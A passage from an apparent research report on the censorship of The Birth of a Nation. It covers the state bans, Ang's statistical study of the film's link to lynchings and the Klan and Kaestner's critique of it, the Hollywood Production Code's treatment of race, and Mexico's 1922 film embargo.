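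The first ban worked partly because the film was hard to move. It travelled with its own orchestra and sound-effects crew, and the Kentucky towns across the river from Cincinnati had no theatre big enough for them. The nearest showings were more than 30 miles away, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *When the Most Racist Movie in History Was Banned, Unbanned, Then Banned*. But the ban did not reduce demand. When the film reached Cincinnati in 1917, it played 85 times and sold an estimated 100,000 tickets. By the time of the second ban, Covington, Kentucky, had built a large theatre, and Ohioans crossed the river to see the film.

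Kansas barred the film from 1915 to 1923 for "inciting racial hatred and sectional bias", according to the Kansas Historical Society. In the early years, a distributor challenging the censors had to appeal to the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state. *The First Amendment Follies* recounts that Governor Arthur Capper said he ignored this duty because the three officials would have spent most of their time watching films. In 1917 the legislature replaced the arrangement with a three-member board appointed by the governor.

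The ban ended on 27 November 1923, when the board passed the film with cuts, according to the record reproduced in The Bioscope's *Kansas Board of Review Movie Index* (2008). A local newspaper report, reprinted in The Morning Sun's *KSCP faculty's sculpture featured in French art show* (2023), said that Kansas had barred the film for ten years, which cannot be right because the film was released in 1915. It also said that the president of the state's cinema owners had opposed showing the film because it might inspire race prejudice, a position that members of the film trade rarely took.

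Legal power alone did not produce a ban. Virginia's board had similar authority but did not act against the film. Canada's provinces had film censors, yet *The Birth of a Nation* ran at Toronto's Alexandra Theatre from 20 September to 9 October 1915. White Canadian audiences cheered the Klan. Black Canadians protested, usually through their churches, and appealed to wartime patriotism and British "fair play", but *A War Within a War* (Marquis, 2014) reports that they were largely unsuccessful.

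### The argument over censorship

The campaigners had tried persuasion, and most of them saw no other way to stop the film. At a Boston protest meeting, Dr Alice W. McKane said that if women could not get rid of it "by fair means it will be by foul means", according to the Boston Herald (1915). She argued that officials would never tolerate such a film about any other people. Several states already censored films, so the campaigners were asking for protection that others received.

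People could oppose censorship without liking the film. When New York mayor William Jay Gaynor vetoed an earlier plan for city film censors, he wrote that past censorships "did immeasurably more harm than good", according to the magazine Reason. Even white liberals who supported civil rights were uneasy about bans.

The two sides were still arguing in 1949, when the NAACP persuaded the mayor of Syracuse, New York, to stop a revival. The playwright Elmer Rice, writing for a committee of the American Civil Liberties Union, warned him that if northern cities could ban this film, southern cities could ban films sympathetic to Black people. Southern censors were already doing so. Memphis had refused *Curley* two years earlier, and Virginia had been cutting Oscar Micheaux's films since the 1920s, so a northern ban had not given them the idea. Rice's warning was stronger as a legal argument, because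 a court that upheld Syracuse's broad power to ban films would have found it harder to deny Memphis the same power.

Rice also trusted title cards that distributors had added to put the film's "traces of race prejudice" in perspective. McEwan (2022), in *Cinema's Original Sin*, calls this naive, since one of the cards still described freed people as "slave-dazed". The theatre waited until the mayor had left office and showed the film in June 1950. Hollywood's own censors were no obstacle by then, because the head of the Production Code office had exempted the film in 1948 as a masterpiece that should be "preserved intact".

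### Did the protests help the film?

*The NAACP and The Birth of a Nation* reports that the historian Melvyn Stokes, who wrote a book about the film, found evidence that the NAACP's campaign did more to attract audiences than to keep them away. Some theatre owners evidently expected protests to attract audiences, because they hired Black people to protest outside, as *The Birth of a Nation and the Making of the NAACP* notes. It is hard to say how many tickets the protests sold, though, because the film was already making a fortune in New York when most of the local campaigns began.

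The case for the protests rests on how they helped the people who took part. Local NAACP members learned to deal with mayors, councils and governors, and the organisation became nationally known. Its growth was less solid than it looked, since minutes from March 1916 show that 4,000 members were behind on their dues. The movement was also much larger than the NAACP. Boston Public Library's *Black History Boston* counts tens of thousands of Black protesters in more than sixty cities. The library's wording places them all before Trotter's arrest in April 1915, but the film had opened in only a few cities by then, so the count probably covers the film's whole first run.

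On 21 September 1915, police with batons and revolvers charged a mostly Black crowd outside the Forrest Theatre in Philadelphia and injured more than twenty people, according to *The Birth of a Nation, Police Brutality, and Black Protest* (Caddoo, 2015). Wesley Graham, a Baptist pastor, was among the badly hurt. In 1918, after the police response to anti-Black riots in the city, Graham and other ministers founded the Colored Protective Association.

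## Did the film cause violence, and did Kansas's ban help?

Campaigners against *The Birth of a Nation* predicted that it would turn white audiences against Black Americans, and the censors who banned it in Ohio and Kansas agreed. Nobody could test the prediction at the time, but a century later the Harvard economist Desmond Ang did so using digitised newspapers. In *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate* (2023), he concluded that the film set off lynchings and race riots, fuelled the revival of the Ku Klux Klan and still affects where hate crimes happen. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

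Ang first had to establish where the film had played. His research assistants searched newspapers from 1914 to 1919 and found 6,266 advertisements for showings, and a trade magazine supplied another 362. According to these records, the film played in 621 of the roughly 3,100 counties in the continental United States, in every state but Kansas. Each road company travelled with its own orchestra and equipment, so the tour took nearly five years. At any point in the tour, some towns had seen the film while similar towns had not yet, and Ang's first method depends on that difference in timing.

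### Before and after the film arrived

For every county and every week from 1913 to 1922, Ang recorded whether a lynching took place and, separately, whether a race riot did. His model splits the result into parts:

*chance of a lynching that week = the county's usual level + the state's level that week + the effect of the film's arrival + luck*

Adjusting for the county's usual level accounts for some places always being more violent than others. Taking out the state's level keeps a violent week across all of Georgia from being attributed to the film. Ang grouped the weeks into five-week "months" and compared each with the last one before the film came. He used only a county's first showing, because where the film returned was less likely to be accidental.

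The method assumes that, without the film, violence in towns on the tour would have risen and fallen with violence in other counties of the same state. This can hold even if the towns on the tour were more racist. It would fail if the film tended to arrive just as trouble was building. Ang found no upward trend in violence in the months beforehand, and he could predict the arrival dates well from factors such as a county's population and when the film had reached the nearest big cities.

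In the month after the film arrived, the weekly chance of a lynching rose by 0.0011, against an average of 0.0003 across all counties and weeks. Ang said in EconoFact's *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023) that a county was about four times more likely to have a lynching or race riot that month. A public summary from the Harvard Kennedy School gives five times. Both figures may describe the same increase, since a rise of almost four times the average brings the rate to almost five times the average.

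The lynching estimate has a p-value of 0.06. If the film had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a hundred, just outside the usual cut-off of five. The estimated rise in riots was 0.00034, also about four times the average of 0.00009, but its p-value is 0.30, so chance could easily have produced it.

The multiples sound large because the events were rare. An extra 0.0011 lynchings per county per week, over five weeks in 621 counties, adds up to three or four lynchings in the whole country. The same calculation for riots gives about one. Only 15 of the counties on the tour had a lynching or a riot in the year after the film arrived. The United States had fewer than 60 lynchings and 20 race riots a year in this period, and a fifth of all counties showed the film, so a proportionate share would be up to 16 a year. This comparison is rough, because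 most lynchings happened in the South and the tour covered a smaller share of southern counties. But it suggests that the year's total was unremarkable and that Ang's case depends on timing. In the six months before the film came, the same counties had two lynchings, neither of them in the last two months.

Standard significance tests can mislead when there are so few events, so Ang also ran a randomisation test. He shuffled the arrival dates among the counties that had shown the film in each state and re-ran the analysis, 500 times in all. Only two shuffles produced a jump in lynchings as large as the real one. For riots, 7.4 per cent of shuffles produced a jump as large as the real one. Ang describes the riot result as significant at the 5 per cent level, but that holds only for his comparison with the later months of the shuffled data, where the figure was 4.8 per cent.

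The shuffles make it unlikely that the dates matched the lynchings by luck, but they can't show whether the film itself mattered or just the crowds that any big film drew. To separate the two, Ang used *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy about an orphan girl that sold over 40 million tickets, compared with an estimated 15 million for Griffith's film. Ang's online appendix shows no surge of violence after *Mickey* reached a county. This comparison is useful, but there were so few events that the main result is imprecise and it is hard to be sure *Mickey* had no effect.

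Counties that had violence after the film were more often in the former Confederacy and tended to have larger Black populations and more racial violence in their past. Ang suggests that the film helped people who were already racist to act together. He also studied killings in the 25 states with early figures by race. In states where the film had reached more people, murders of non-white people rose over the following decade, but murders of white people did not. Many other things changed in those states over ten years, so this supports the lynching result but doesn't prove it. The film probably did lead to a handful of lynchings soon after it arrived. The evidence on riots is too thin to say whether the film caused any.

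### Theatres and Klan chapters

Historical evidence, as well as statistics, links the film to the Klan. The original Klan had dissolved in the 1870s. William Simmons, a preacher, founded a new one by burning a cross on Stone Mountain in Georgia on Thanksgiving Day 1915, a week before the film opened in Atlanta. He advertised for members beside the film's showtimes. By all historical accounts, the old Klan never burned crosses and had no standard white uniform. The new Klan took both from the film and the fiction it was based on. But Simmons also drew on the recent lynching of Leo Frank, a Jewish factory manager in Georgia. The new Klan also grew slowly at first, with only five known local chapters by the end of 1919, though it had 1,047 by 1925.

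Ang wanted to know whether the film influenced where Klan chapters appeared. He couldn't compare counties before and after the film, because there was no Klan before it. By 1930, 56 per cent of the counties that screened the film had a chapter, against 25 per cent of those that did not. But the counties that screened it had on average four times as many people, and more of them lived in towns. Once Ang adjusted for population, literacy, newspapers, past lynchings and other measured differences, the 31-point gap shrank to 11 points.

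Adjustment deals only with what someone has measured, so Ang turned to an instrument. In statistics an instrument is something that affected who got the treatment but had no other connection with the outcome. His was whether a county had a theatre in 1914. Nobody built a theatre in 1914 to show a film that had not come out, but a county without one was much less likely to get it. The calculation has three steps:

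1. Other things equal, a county with a theatre in 1914 was 21.9 points more likely to screen the film.
2. It was also 14.5 points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930.
3. If the film was the only reason that theatres went with Klan chapters, the whole 14.5 points must come from the extra 21.9 counties in every hundred that got the film. Dividing 14.5 by 21.9 gives 0.66, a rise of 66 points.

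The 66-point estimate is twice the raw gap and six times the adjusted one. One reason is that it describes counties that got the film only because they had a theatre. Large cities would have had the film anyway, so they add little to the estimate.

Ang adds two explanations. Distributors targeted wealthy city audiences who could pay up to $2 a seat, while the Klan recruited mostly from the lower middle class in medium-sized towns, so a plain comparison would understate the film's effect. Some showings must also be missing from the newspaper record, so some counties that saw the film are counted among those that did not, which also makes the plain comparison understate the effect. The missing showings make the figure in step 1 too small as well, and dividing by it gives too large an answer. Ang accepts that the truth may lie between the two estimates, 11 and 66 points.

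The division magnifies any other error in the same way. If theatre towns were 3 points more likely to have a Klan chapter for an unrelated reason, such as a stronger habit of joining clubs, the final estimate would be about 14 points too high. In counties with low church membership, Ang estimates a rise of 101 points, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise the method becomes in smaller samples.

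Ang checked the instrument carefully. Once he had adjusted for the other differences, theatres in 1914 were almost unrelated to earlier riots, the Democratic vote or the extent of slavery in 1860. Counties whose first theatre opened before 1918 were more likely to have a Klan chapter, and those whose first theatre opened later were not, which fits a tour that ended in 1919. Showings of *Mickey* did not predict chapters either, after he allowed for the overlap between the two films' routes. These checks make the direction of the effect look fairly secure, but not its size or Ang's estimate that the film brought over a million men into the Klan, which he reached by scaling up from the same method.

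### What Kansas can and cannot show

Kansas barred the film until November 1923, so its theatres could not show it during the tour. Ang used this as another test. If theatres were associated with Klan chapters for some reason other than the film, they should have been in Kansas too.

Outside Kansas, counties with a theatre in 1914 were 14.6 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. Inside Kansas they were 13.8 points less likely, but because the state has only 105 counties, the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference. The gap between the two figures is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it. Three other measures of theatres, such as the number of seats in the largest one, gave the same pattern.

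The test compares Kansas counties with each other, and the ban covered all of them. It can show whether having a theatre made a difference when the film was missing, which is what Ang needed to know about his instrument. It can't show whether the ban worked, because it doesn't estimate how many chapters Kansas would have had if the film had been allowed in.

Simple comparisons with other states show more Klan activity in Kansas, despite the ban. About 35 per cent of Kansas counties had a Klan chapter by 1930, against 31 per cent elsewhere. Klan membership rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher in Kansas than in Nebraska or Missouri, where the film was shown. Ang takes these figures from the historian Kenneth Jackson and uses them to show that Kansas was not an especially tolerant place.

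The Klan's membership in Kansas doesn't show that the ban backfired. Kansas may have been receptive to the Klan for reasons unrelated to cinema, and the Klan might have had even more members there if the film had played. The ban also couldn't keep the Klan out. Once Simmons had borrowed the robes and the burning cross in Georgia, recruiters could take them to a state where nobody had seen the film. People in eastern Kansas could also cross into Missouri to watch it, just as Ohioans later crossed the river to Kentucky.

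Ohio is not much help as a second case because the film reached the state in February 1917, while the tour was still going. That leaves only Kansas, and nobody can separate the effect of its ban from everything else that made the state different. The ban kept the film off Kansas screens, but it is not known whether this kept anyone out of the Klan.

### Kaestner's objections

The sharpest published criticism came from another economist, Robert Kaestner, in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate"* (2023). Kaestner re-examined Ang's evidence on all three outcomes: the early violence, the Klan chapters, and this century's hate groups and hate crimes. He called the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and its claims misleading. He also argued that historians already had strong evidence for why the second Klan rose so quickly between 1919 and 1924 and fell so quickly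 between 1925 and 1927.

According to Econ Journal Watch's *Volume 20, Issue 2, September 2023*, Kaestner's article was ready too late for the journal to ask Ang to reply in the same issue, but the journal invited him to reply later. He does not appear to have replied.

The historical objection has some force. The film had finished its tour by the end of 1919, when the Klan was still tiny. A Lumen Learning textbook describes the Klan as largely confined to Georgia and Alabama until 1920, when Simmons began professional recruiting and chapters spread across the country. Ang reports the same sequence. If paid recruiters explain when the Klan took off, the film can at most explain where they found willing listeners. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on how much the film mattered. Ang's main measure is whether a county had ever had a chapter by 1930, which can't help explain why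 national membership had dwindled to 30,000 by then.

The First World War is another possible explanation for where Klan chapters appeared. Serlin (2023), in *The Export Boom and the Backlash*, found that counties whose factories gained from wartime exports had more Klan chapters and saw riots in the "Red Summer" of 1919, when white mobs attacked Black communities in many cities. Those counties also grew in population, output and wages. Ang's adjustments use data from before the war, so they could fail to account for a later boom. But after he adjusted for starting conditions, his theatre counties differed little from others in population at any point from 1900 to 1940. An export boom large enough to explain his result should have produced a larger difference. He did not run the same check on factory output or wages.

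Kaestner's scepticism seems most justified for the modern claims. Ang estimates that counties where the film was shown have 1.2 more hate crimes a year per 100,000 people this century, 85 per cent above the average, and are 37 percentage points more likely to host a hate group. He attributes nearly all of this to the Klan chapters of the 1920s, but says the calculation requires strong assumptions. Other lasting differences between towns that had a theatre in 1914 and towns that did not could also have affected the result over the following century.

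### Newspapers and enlistment

In *Reconciliation Narratives* (2021), Esposito, Rotesi and two other economists used the same tour to study whether the film changed how white Americans in the North and South saw each other. The film told the "Lost Cause" version of the Civil War, in which the South had fought nobly and Black people had caused the quarrel. The economists used the text of local newspapers to track support for national unity in each county, month by month.

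After the film came to a county, its newspapers used more patriotic and less divisive language, and more men joined the armed forces. Ang notes that *Reconciliation Narratives* also found newspapers using the phrase "White Americans" more often. The version published in 2023 connects the racism with the reconciliation through a "common-enemy" argument that white northerners and southerners could make peace by uniting against Black people. Griffith made the same appeal in a title card that described the former enemies as united "in common defence of their Aryan birthright".

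Charles Williams of the Ohio board objected that the film would revive hatred between North and South, and Kansas cited "sectional bias". They seem to have been wrong about that. A censor who judged the film only by whether it set white Americans against each other would have had a reason to approve it.

The two teams worked independently at first and later shared their lists of showings. Esposito and her colleagues identified 442 counties, and the lists agreed for 83 per cent of the counties that both covered. When Ang used their list instead of his own, he still found an effect on Klan chapters, but the gap between his plain and instrumented estimates grew considerably. This fits his explanation that missing showings inflate the larger estimate.

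### From one long film to many short clips

Ang chose to study 1915 partly because a modern study of this kind would be very difficult. He points out that most people today have already seen a great deal of racist and violent material, so an experiment that shows them one more example measures only the effect of that example. A weak result would not show that the earlier material had been harmless. His own study estimates the effect of a single three-hour film. About a fifth of white American adults saw it within two years, and many of them had never seen anything like it. That estimate can't sensibly be scaled down to give the effect of an eight-second generated clip.

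However, racial caricatures such as the minstrel thief and the faithful slave had been on stage and in one-reel films for years before 1915, and people in counties where Griffith's film never played had seen them too. Ang was therefore comparing the ordinary racist entertainment of the day with a film that also made heroes of a named organisation and gave it a costume and a ritual to copy. His results are a better guide to generated videos that glorify a violent group than to a clip of a minstrel figure stealing a watermelon. They don't show whether thousands of such clips harm people more gradually.

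The best evidence on attitudes is a 1931 experiment, described by Ang, from the Payne Fund studies, an early research programme on films and children. Researchers asked white schoolchildren whether they agreed with 24 statements about Black people. After watching *The Birth of a Nation*, the children expressed more prejudice, and the change persisted. They had grown up with cinema, so familiarity with films did not protect them. But they too watched a long, gripping story, which is different from scrolling past a joke.

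Part of the film's effect may have come from a whole town seeing the Klan cheered in public. A clip that each person watches alone on a phone would lack that part, unless comments and share counts have a similar effect. Ang cites research on Russia by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that social media led to hate crimes only in places that were already xenophobic. His own lynching result is similar, with the violence in counties that had a history of it. A study of generated clips that looked only at the average viewer could miss an effect like that.

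## What did Hollywood's own code do to racial depiction?

For 26 years, the rulebook of Hollywood's trade association banned sexual relationships between Black and white characters but had no general rule against insulting a race. The big film companies had set up the association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, in 1922 under Will Hays. From 1934, its reviewers read almost every Hollywood script before shooting began, so they could stop a scene before any state board had the chance to cut it.

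### How "race" dropped out of the rules

The association's first list of rules came out of a lunch at the Hollywood Athletic Club, where, Piepenburg recounts, Hays and six colleagues chose subjects that censors regularly cut. The *International Review of Educational Cinematography* (1929) dates the formal resolution to a New York meeting in October 1927. *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927) listed 11 things films must not show and 25 that needed care.

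The sixth banned subject was "Miscegenation (sex relationships between the white and black races)". The eleventh was "Willful offense to any nation, race or creed", which in principle protected Black Americans from insult. The word "willful" made the clause easy to evade, because a director who filmed a Black thief with a stolen melon could say he had only meant to be funny.

Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted most of the Production Code, which replaced the list in 1930. Hollywood's producers adopted it in February and the national association in March, according to Ilian Film's *The Motion Picture Production Code*. The Code's text, *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)* (1930), repeats the list's ban on sex between Black and white people and adds the words "is forbidden".

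The clause on offence survived only in part. "Nation" became a section called "National Feelings", which required films to represent the people of other nations fairly, and "creed" became a section on religion, which barred ridicule of any faith. "Race" disappeared, and Lord did not explain the omission in the long statement of reasons he attached to the Code.

A Japanese villain like the one in *The Cheat* could now violate the Code's rule on depicting other nations, but no clause covered Gus, the Black soldier in *The Birth of a Nation*, because he was American. Another rule made racism harder to show by forbidding films to ridicule the law. Lord's reasons added that a film could portray a single court as unjust but not the court system, which would have made it hard to make an honest film about southern justice in the 1930s.

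The Code first restricted ethnic slurs on 1 November 1939, under the heading of profanity, according to the successive versions collated on the website *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*. Studios were to omit ten slurs, including the one for Mexicans that Essanay had put in a film title in 1914. The stated reason was that these words offended cinema-goers in the United States and "more particularly" those abroad. By the mid-1940s the association had softened the instruction, writing instead that its reviewers "may take cognizance" of the offence.

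In December 1956 the association dropped the ban on interracial sex and barred any film that "tends to incite bigotry or hatred among peoples of differing races".

| Date | Sex between Black and white characters | Insults to a race |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Ban | Ban on "willful offense" |
| 1930 | Ban | No rule |
| 1939 | Ban | Ban on ten slurs |
| 1956 | No specific rule | Ban on inciting bigotry; advice to avoid nine slurs |

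### The seal and the theatres

At first the studios could mostly ignore these rules. Some producers returned the 1927 list with "Return to sender" scrawled on the envelope, and in 1929 producers submitted only 21 per cent of their scripts. The association made script submission compulsory in 1931, but a studio that disliked a decision could appeal to a "jury" of Hollywood executives. According to *Show Stoppers* (Koppes, 2012), the jury usually took the studio's side because each juror knew he might soon need his colleagues' votes for his own film.

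In 1934 the association created the Production Code Administration (PCA) and put Joseph Breen, a Catholic former press agent, in charge. Review then worked like this:

1. The studio sent in its script, and Breen's staff replied by letter with the changes they wanted.
2. The two sides negotiated, often face to face, until they agreed on a version.
3. The staff watched the finished film and, if it satisfied them, granted a seal.
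4. A studio could appeal only to the association's board in New York, where Hays took part. Few studios tried, and the board rarely overruled Breen.

In the routine case of *His Girl Friday*, a 1940 comedy about reporters, Breen warned that the script might "give serious offense" to journalists. Five days later he met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks, who agreed to cut the drunken newspapermen, according to *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. The Code had no clause protecting journalists, so the lack of one for Black Americans didn't prevent Breen from objecting to caricatures of them.

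A studio that released a film without the seal faced a $25,000 fine, but losing access to theatres was a bigger threat. Koppes estimates that the major companies' chains owned about a fifth of the country's theatres and took 50 to 80 per cent of the revenue. In the big cities, the five largest companies owned 70 per cent of the first-run theatres and agreed to show only PCA-approved films there. Other theatres chose films based on their first-run success, so a film without a seal had little chance of earning its money back.

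The PCA rarely needed to reject a submission. Piepenburg reports that it turned down 40 of nearly 6,000 outright between 1935 and 1945, and later approved 13 of the 40. Most disputes ended with a new draft of the script. Audiences in other states might still see a scene that Virginia's board had cut, but no audience could see one that the studio had removed from the script, because it was never filmed.

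### What the studios got out of it

Koppes treats the PCA as a business arrangement. The censorship boards of New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Chicago covered some of the most valuable markets, where the big companies owned many theatres. In the silent era, a local cut rarely changed a film much. After sound arrived, removing a line of dialogue could make the rest of a scene unintelligible, and it was cheaper to change the script.

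The studios also feared new laws. In 1922 Massachusetts voted on whether to create a state censorship board, and the association reportedly spent $150,000 opposing it. The proposal lost by 563,173 votes to 208,252. By the early 1930s reformers wanted a federal board, and Congress was considering bills against block booking, which made independent theatres buy films in packages, including some not yet made.

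The third problem was competition among the studios. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and several studios went bankrupt. Each studio had a reason to make its films more sexually daring than its rivals', although this increased the risk of boycotts and federal control for all of them. A threatened Catholic boycott pushed them to accept stricter enforcement. Koppes compares the PCA to the discipline that any cartel needs, since it stopped any studio from gaining at the others' expense.

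These motives help explain how the office dealt with race. The companies wanted every film to play to adults and children everywhere, so they had a reason to avoid offending any market that could refuse it. Koppes notes that the South was a relatively small market but had particular influence on how films portrayed race.

### The file on *Laughter in Hell*

The Code's text was only part of the rules. In *Cinema Civil Rights* (2015), Ellen Scott describes an unwritten "Industry Policy" on subjects the Code did not mention, including race relations. She traces it to the Studio Relations Committee, which reviewed scripts from 1926 to 1934 and was the weaker predecessor of the Production Code Administration. Jason Joy headed the committee for most of that time. His right-hand man, Lamar Trotti, was a white southerner who defended segregation and thought the industry should avoid alienating even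 the Klan's supporters.

In 1932 Universal sent the committee a synopsis of *Laughter in Hell*. Barney, a slow-witted white man, kills his wife and her lover and goes to a chain gang in Alabama. He befriends a Black prisoner named Jackson, sees prison officials lynch four Black inmates, and escapes.

Joy's first worry was the Alabama setting, because of "the South's dislike of criticism", but he told Hays that if such brutality still existed, the studio should be free to say so. Trotti wanted more protection for the South and suggested setting the story in the 1880s, adding some humane officials and making clear that Barney deserved to be in prison.

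When the first draft arrived, Joy suggested making one of the hanged men white, "to avoid a note of racial prejudice". The change would have hidden the prejudice of the officials who hanged them. Universal kept all four victims Black.

A week later Joy's demands were firmer. He told Universal that it would violate "policy" to:

- name any southern state
- contrast a drooping American flag in the prison with a proud Confederate flag in the courtroom
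- suggest that Black and white prisoners shared a cage, though they could appear in the same camp

He also wanted the hanging scene removed and doubted that a chain-gang boss would have the right to execute prisoners. If Universal insisted on keeping it, he asked the studio to leave out the noose around a man's neck and the shadows of the bodies, and to suggest the rest.

Carl Laemmle, who ran the studio, refused. The director, Edward Cahn, filmed the lynching graphically. Censors in New York, Ohio, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Chicago then did what Joy could not and removed nearly all of the scene. Ohio allowed a view of a rope hanging from a tree as the prisoners approached. New York let audiences see the prisoners climb onto a cart and the cart drive away. Pennsylvania allowed a little more, including the rope pulling tight. These boards also cut a scene in which the guards whip Barney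 and Jackson together.

Joy had lost his argument with Universal, but the cuts gave other studios a good reason to take his advice. According to Scott, *Laughter in Hell* contained the only lynching of Black characters that American audiences could see on screen in the 1930s. From 1934, Breen could withhold a seal, so studio heads could no longer refuse such advice as easily as Laemmle had.

Joy made similar requests about two other chain-gang films of 1932. He asked the makers of *I Am a Fugitive from a Chain Gang* to use fewer Black extras so that the southern setting would be less obvious, but producer Darryl Zanuck ignored him. He also asked RKO not to chain Black and white prisoners together in *Hell's Highway*, and RKO agreed. An RKO official also cut scenes in which an all-white posse lynched Black men. Joy usually let finished films keep crowd scenes in which Black and white extras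 mingled, along with the racial jokes and insults in those scenes, but he objected when a script called for racial mixing, especially in the South.

Scott argues that the office gradually taught studios to raise civil rights issues without mentioning race. MGM's *Fury* (1936), for example, attacks lynch mobs, but the mob's intended victim is a white man wrongly suspected of kidnapping. White audiences could condemn lynching without being reminded that most of its victims were Black.

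### *Imitation of Life* and the meaning of "miscegenation"

Universal ran into the code's ban on interracial sex in 1934 with *Imitation of Life*. Stankiewicz, in *'I want to be white, like I look'*, describes the film's central conflict, between a Black mother, Delilah, and her light-skinned daughter, Peola, who tries to pass as white. The story has no sexual relationship between a Black and a white character, but the office seems to have worried about what Peola's complexion implied about her ancestors.

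*Picturizing Race* (Courtney, 1998) reports from the office's files that Hays wrote to Universal of the PCA's "considerable worry" and urged the studio to drop the project in case it came "very near the borderline". Universal made the film anyway. Courtney found that the censors were thoroughly confused about what the clause meant. The Code defined the offence as a sexual relationship, but they were applying the ban to a story about the daughter of two Black parents.

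Fredi Washington, who played Peola, was Black. Fifteen years later, Twentieth Century-Fox cast a white actress, Jeanne Crain, as the Black nurse in *Pinky*. The film could then show the heroine embracing her white fiancé with two white performers on screen.

### Fewer slurs, the same servants

The association defended the Code as a voluntary system that protected free expression by making outside control unnecessary. The Code's 1944 foreword reads, "No one is compelled to produce motion pictures in accordance with the Code." That was technically true, but a film without a seal could not play in most of the best theatres.

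A better defence is that the Code gave producers one national standard, which the industry could revise more easily than a legislature could revise a law. Nakkab argues along these lines in *Lights, Camera, Action! How Hollywood Avoided Eternal Federal Censorship*. The record on race gives this some support, since the industry dropped its ban on interracial relationships in 1956, more than ten years before the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. But the industry had kept its ban for 26 years, which is a long time for a flexible system. The standard was also unpredictable on race, because much of the policy was unwritten and the censors disagreed about the written part. State boards also kept cutting films that had the Code's seal.

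The strongest point in the office's favour is that it removed slurs. Scott found that studios were already cutting racially offensive language in the 1930s, before the 1939 list, largely because they feared boycotts and lost ticket sales. This probably spared Black cinema-goers many insults. Orr (2022) points out in *Hollywood and the Censors' Ball* that the same office kept interracial couples off the screen.

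Removing slurs did not remove the caricatures. *Gone with the Wind* opened six weeks after the association adopted its list. Its Black characters include Mammy, the devoted servant played by Hattie McDaniel, and Prissy, a foolish, frightened maid whose lies are comic. Its white characters say "darkies", which was not on the list. Scott (2013), in *More than a "Passing" Sophistication*, writes that the maid or the butler is probably the first figure people imagine when they think of Black roles in 1930s Hollywood. She suggests that such films arguably made Black servitude look like a natural part of a glamorous class system.

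Blackface also passed review. Mickey Rooney and Judy Garland perform a minstrel show in MGM's *Babes in Arms* (1939), and Bing Crosby sings in blackface in Paramount's *Holiday Inn* (1942). In 1948 Breen exempted *The Birth of a Nation*.

A PCA reviewer could find a forbidden word by reading the script, much as a simple prompt filter does now. Objecting to Mammy would have meant objecting to the whole role and to dozens like it. The PCA had little commercial reason to do so, because white southern audiences accepted Black servants on screen. Its policy pushed studios towards the same roles that Virginia's censors accepted, but did so before filming began.

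### How the Code lost its hold

The Justice Department sued the major companies in 1938 over their control of theatres. In 1948, in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, the Supreme Court found that they had conspired to fix admission prices and favoured large theatre chains over independents. The companies then had to separate from their theatres, which no longer had to follow a studio's promise to show only approved films. The fine was also in doubt because the association's lawyers feared it broke antitrust law.

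The director Otto Preminger tested the new situation in 1953, when the PCA refused a seal to his mildly risqué comedy *The Moon Is Blue*. He released it through independent distributors and made a good profit. Two years later he released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, also without approval, and Frank Sinatra received an Oscar nomination for it. By then attendance had fallen to half its wartime level, partly because of television, and studios had more reason to offer something viewers could not see at home.

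These two films broke rules about sex and drugs, but the rules on race changed more slowly. Scott links the PCA's gradual shift to wider cultural changes, including the democratic language of the Second World War, a backlash among white southerners and the civil rights movement. After the 1956 revision, Zanuck produced *Island in the Sun* (1957), in which Harry Belafonte and Joan Fontaine play a couple who never kiss. Scott still found a white racist publication in the Virginia board's files that attacked Fontaine for taking the part.

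The anti-bigotry clause of 1956 finally put race back among the subjects the Code protected, though its wording was open to abuse. Virginia's censors had already used the phrase "racial hatred" to justify suppressing an anti-Nazi film.

The association rewrote the Code in 1966 and replaced it with age ratings two years later. Reviewers stopped vetting scripts and classified finished films as G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for restricted or X for adults only. Piepenburg lists sex, violence, language and drug use among the things raters consider. A studio could now film a minstrel show, or a lynching like the one in *Laughter in Hell*, without clearing the script first.

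## Whose complaints did the studios act on?

In April 1922 Mexico banned all of Paramount's films because one of them showed Mexican bandits about to rape Gloria Swanson's character. After talks that began in October, Hollywood's new trade association promised in writing to stop making films that offended Mexicans. Black Americans had been protesting against films since at least 1915, but studio executives did not make the NAACP a general promise until 1942, and nobody enforced it.

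### Mexico's embargo

Mexico had complained before. In 1917 its consuls began asking foreign mayors and police chiefs to stop films that ridiculed Mexicans. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson told Mexican journalists that he would make American producers withdraw films that insulted friendly nations. The studios changed little. The film historian Aurelio de los Reyes explains in *El gobierno mexicano y las películas denigrantes. 1920-1931* that they had little to lose, since Mexico was a minor market where audiences preferred European films.

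By 1922 Mexico was the most important buyer of American films in Latin America. President Álvaro Obregón told his consuls around the world to report demeaning films, and on 4 April he banned all Paramount films until the company withdrew Swanson's *Her Husband's Trade Mark* worldwide. Paramount had just arranged to supply Mexico's leading theatre circuit, and customs inspectors seized 236 reels from its shipment. Obregón then extended the ban to other companies, and the list of offending films grew to 28, half of them from members of the trade association. Brazil, Chile and Argentina also banned films that Mexico found offensive.

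Will Hays, the head of the association, described the complaint in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955) as "a virtual ban on all American pictures". That overstates Obregón's order, which named particular companies, but Hays had reason to worry about markets beyond Mexico. The industry regarded Mexico as a gateway to the rest of Latin America, according to *As a Mexican I Feel It's My Duty* (2006), a study of the Mexican campaign.

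The United States did not recognise Obregón's government, so the studios could not rely on diplomats and at first did not even know which Mexican official to approach. The association eventually sent a negotiator to Mexico City, where he met Obregón several times and agreed that its members would:

- make no films that offended Mexico
- cut offensive scenes from existing films
- do what they could to get offensive films withdrawn, including those of non-members
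- make no films that offended other Latin American countries

In return, Obregón lifted the ban and promised to act against pirated copies of the members' films.

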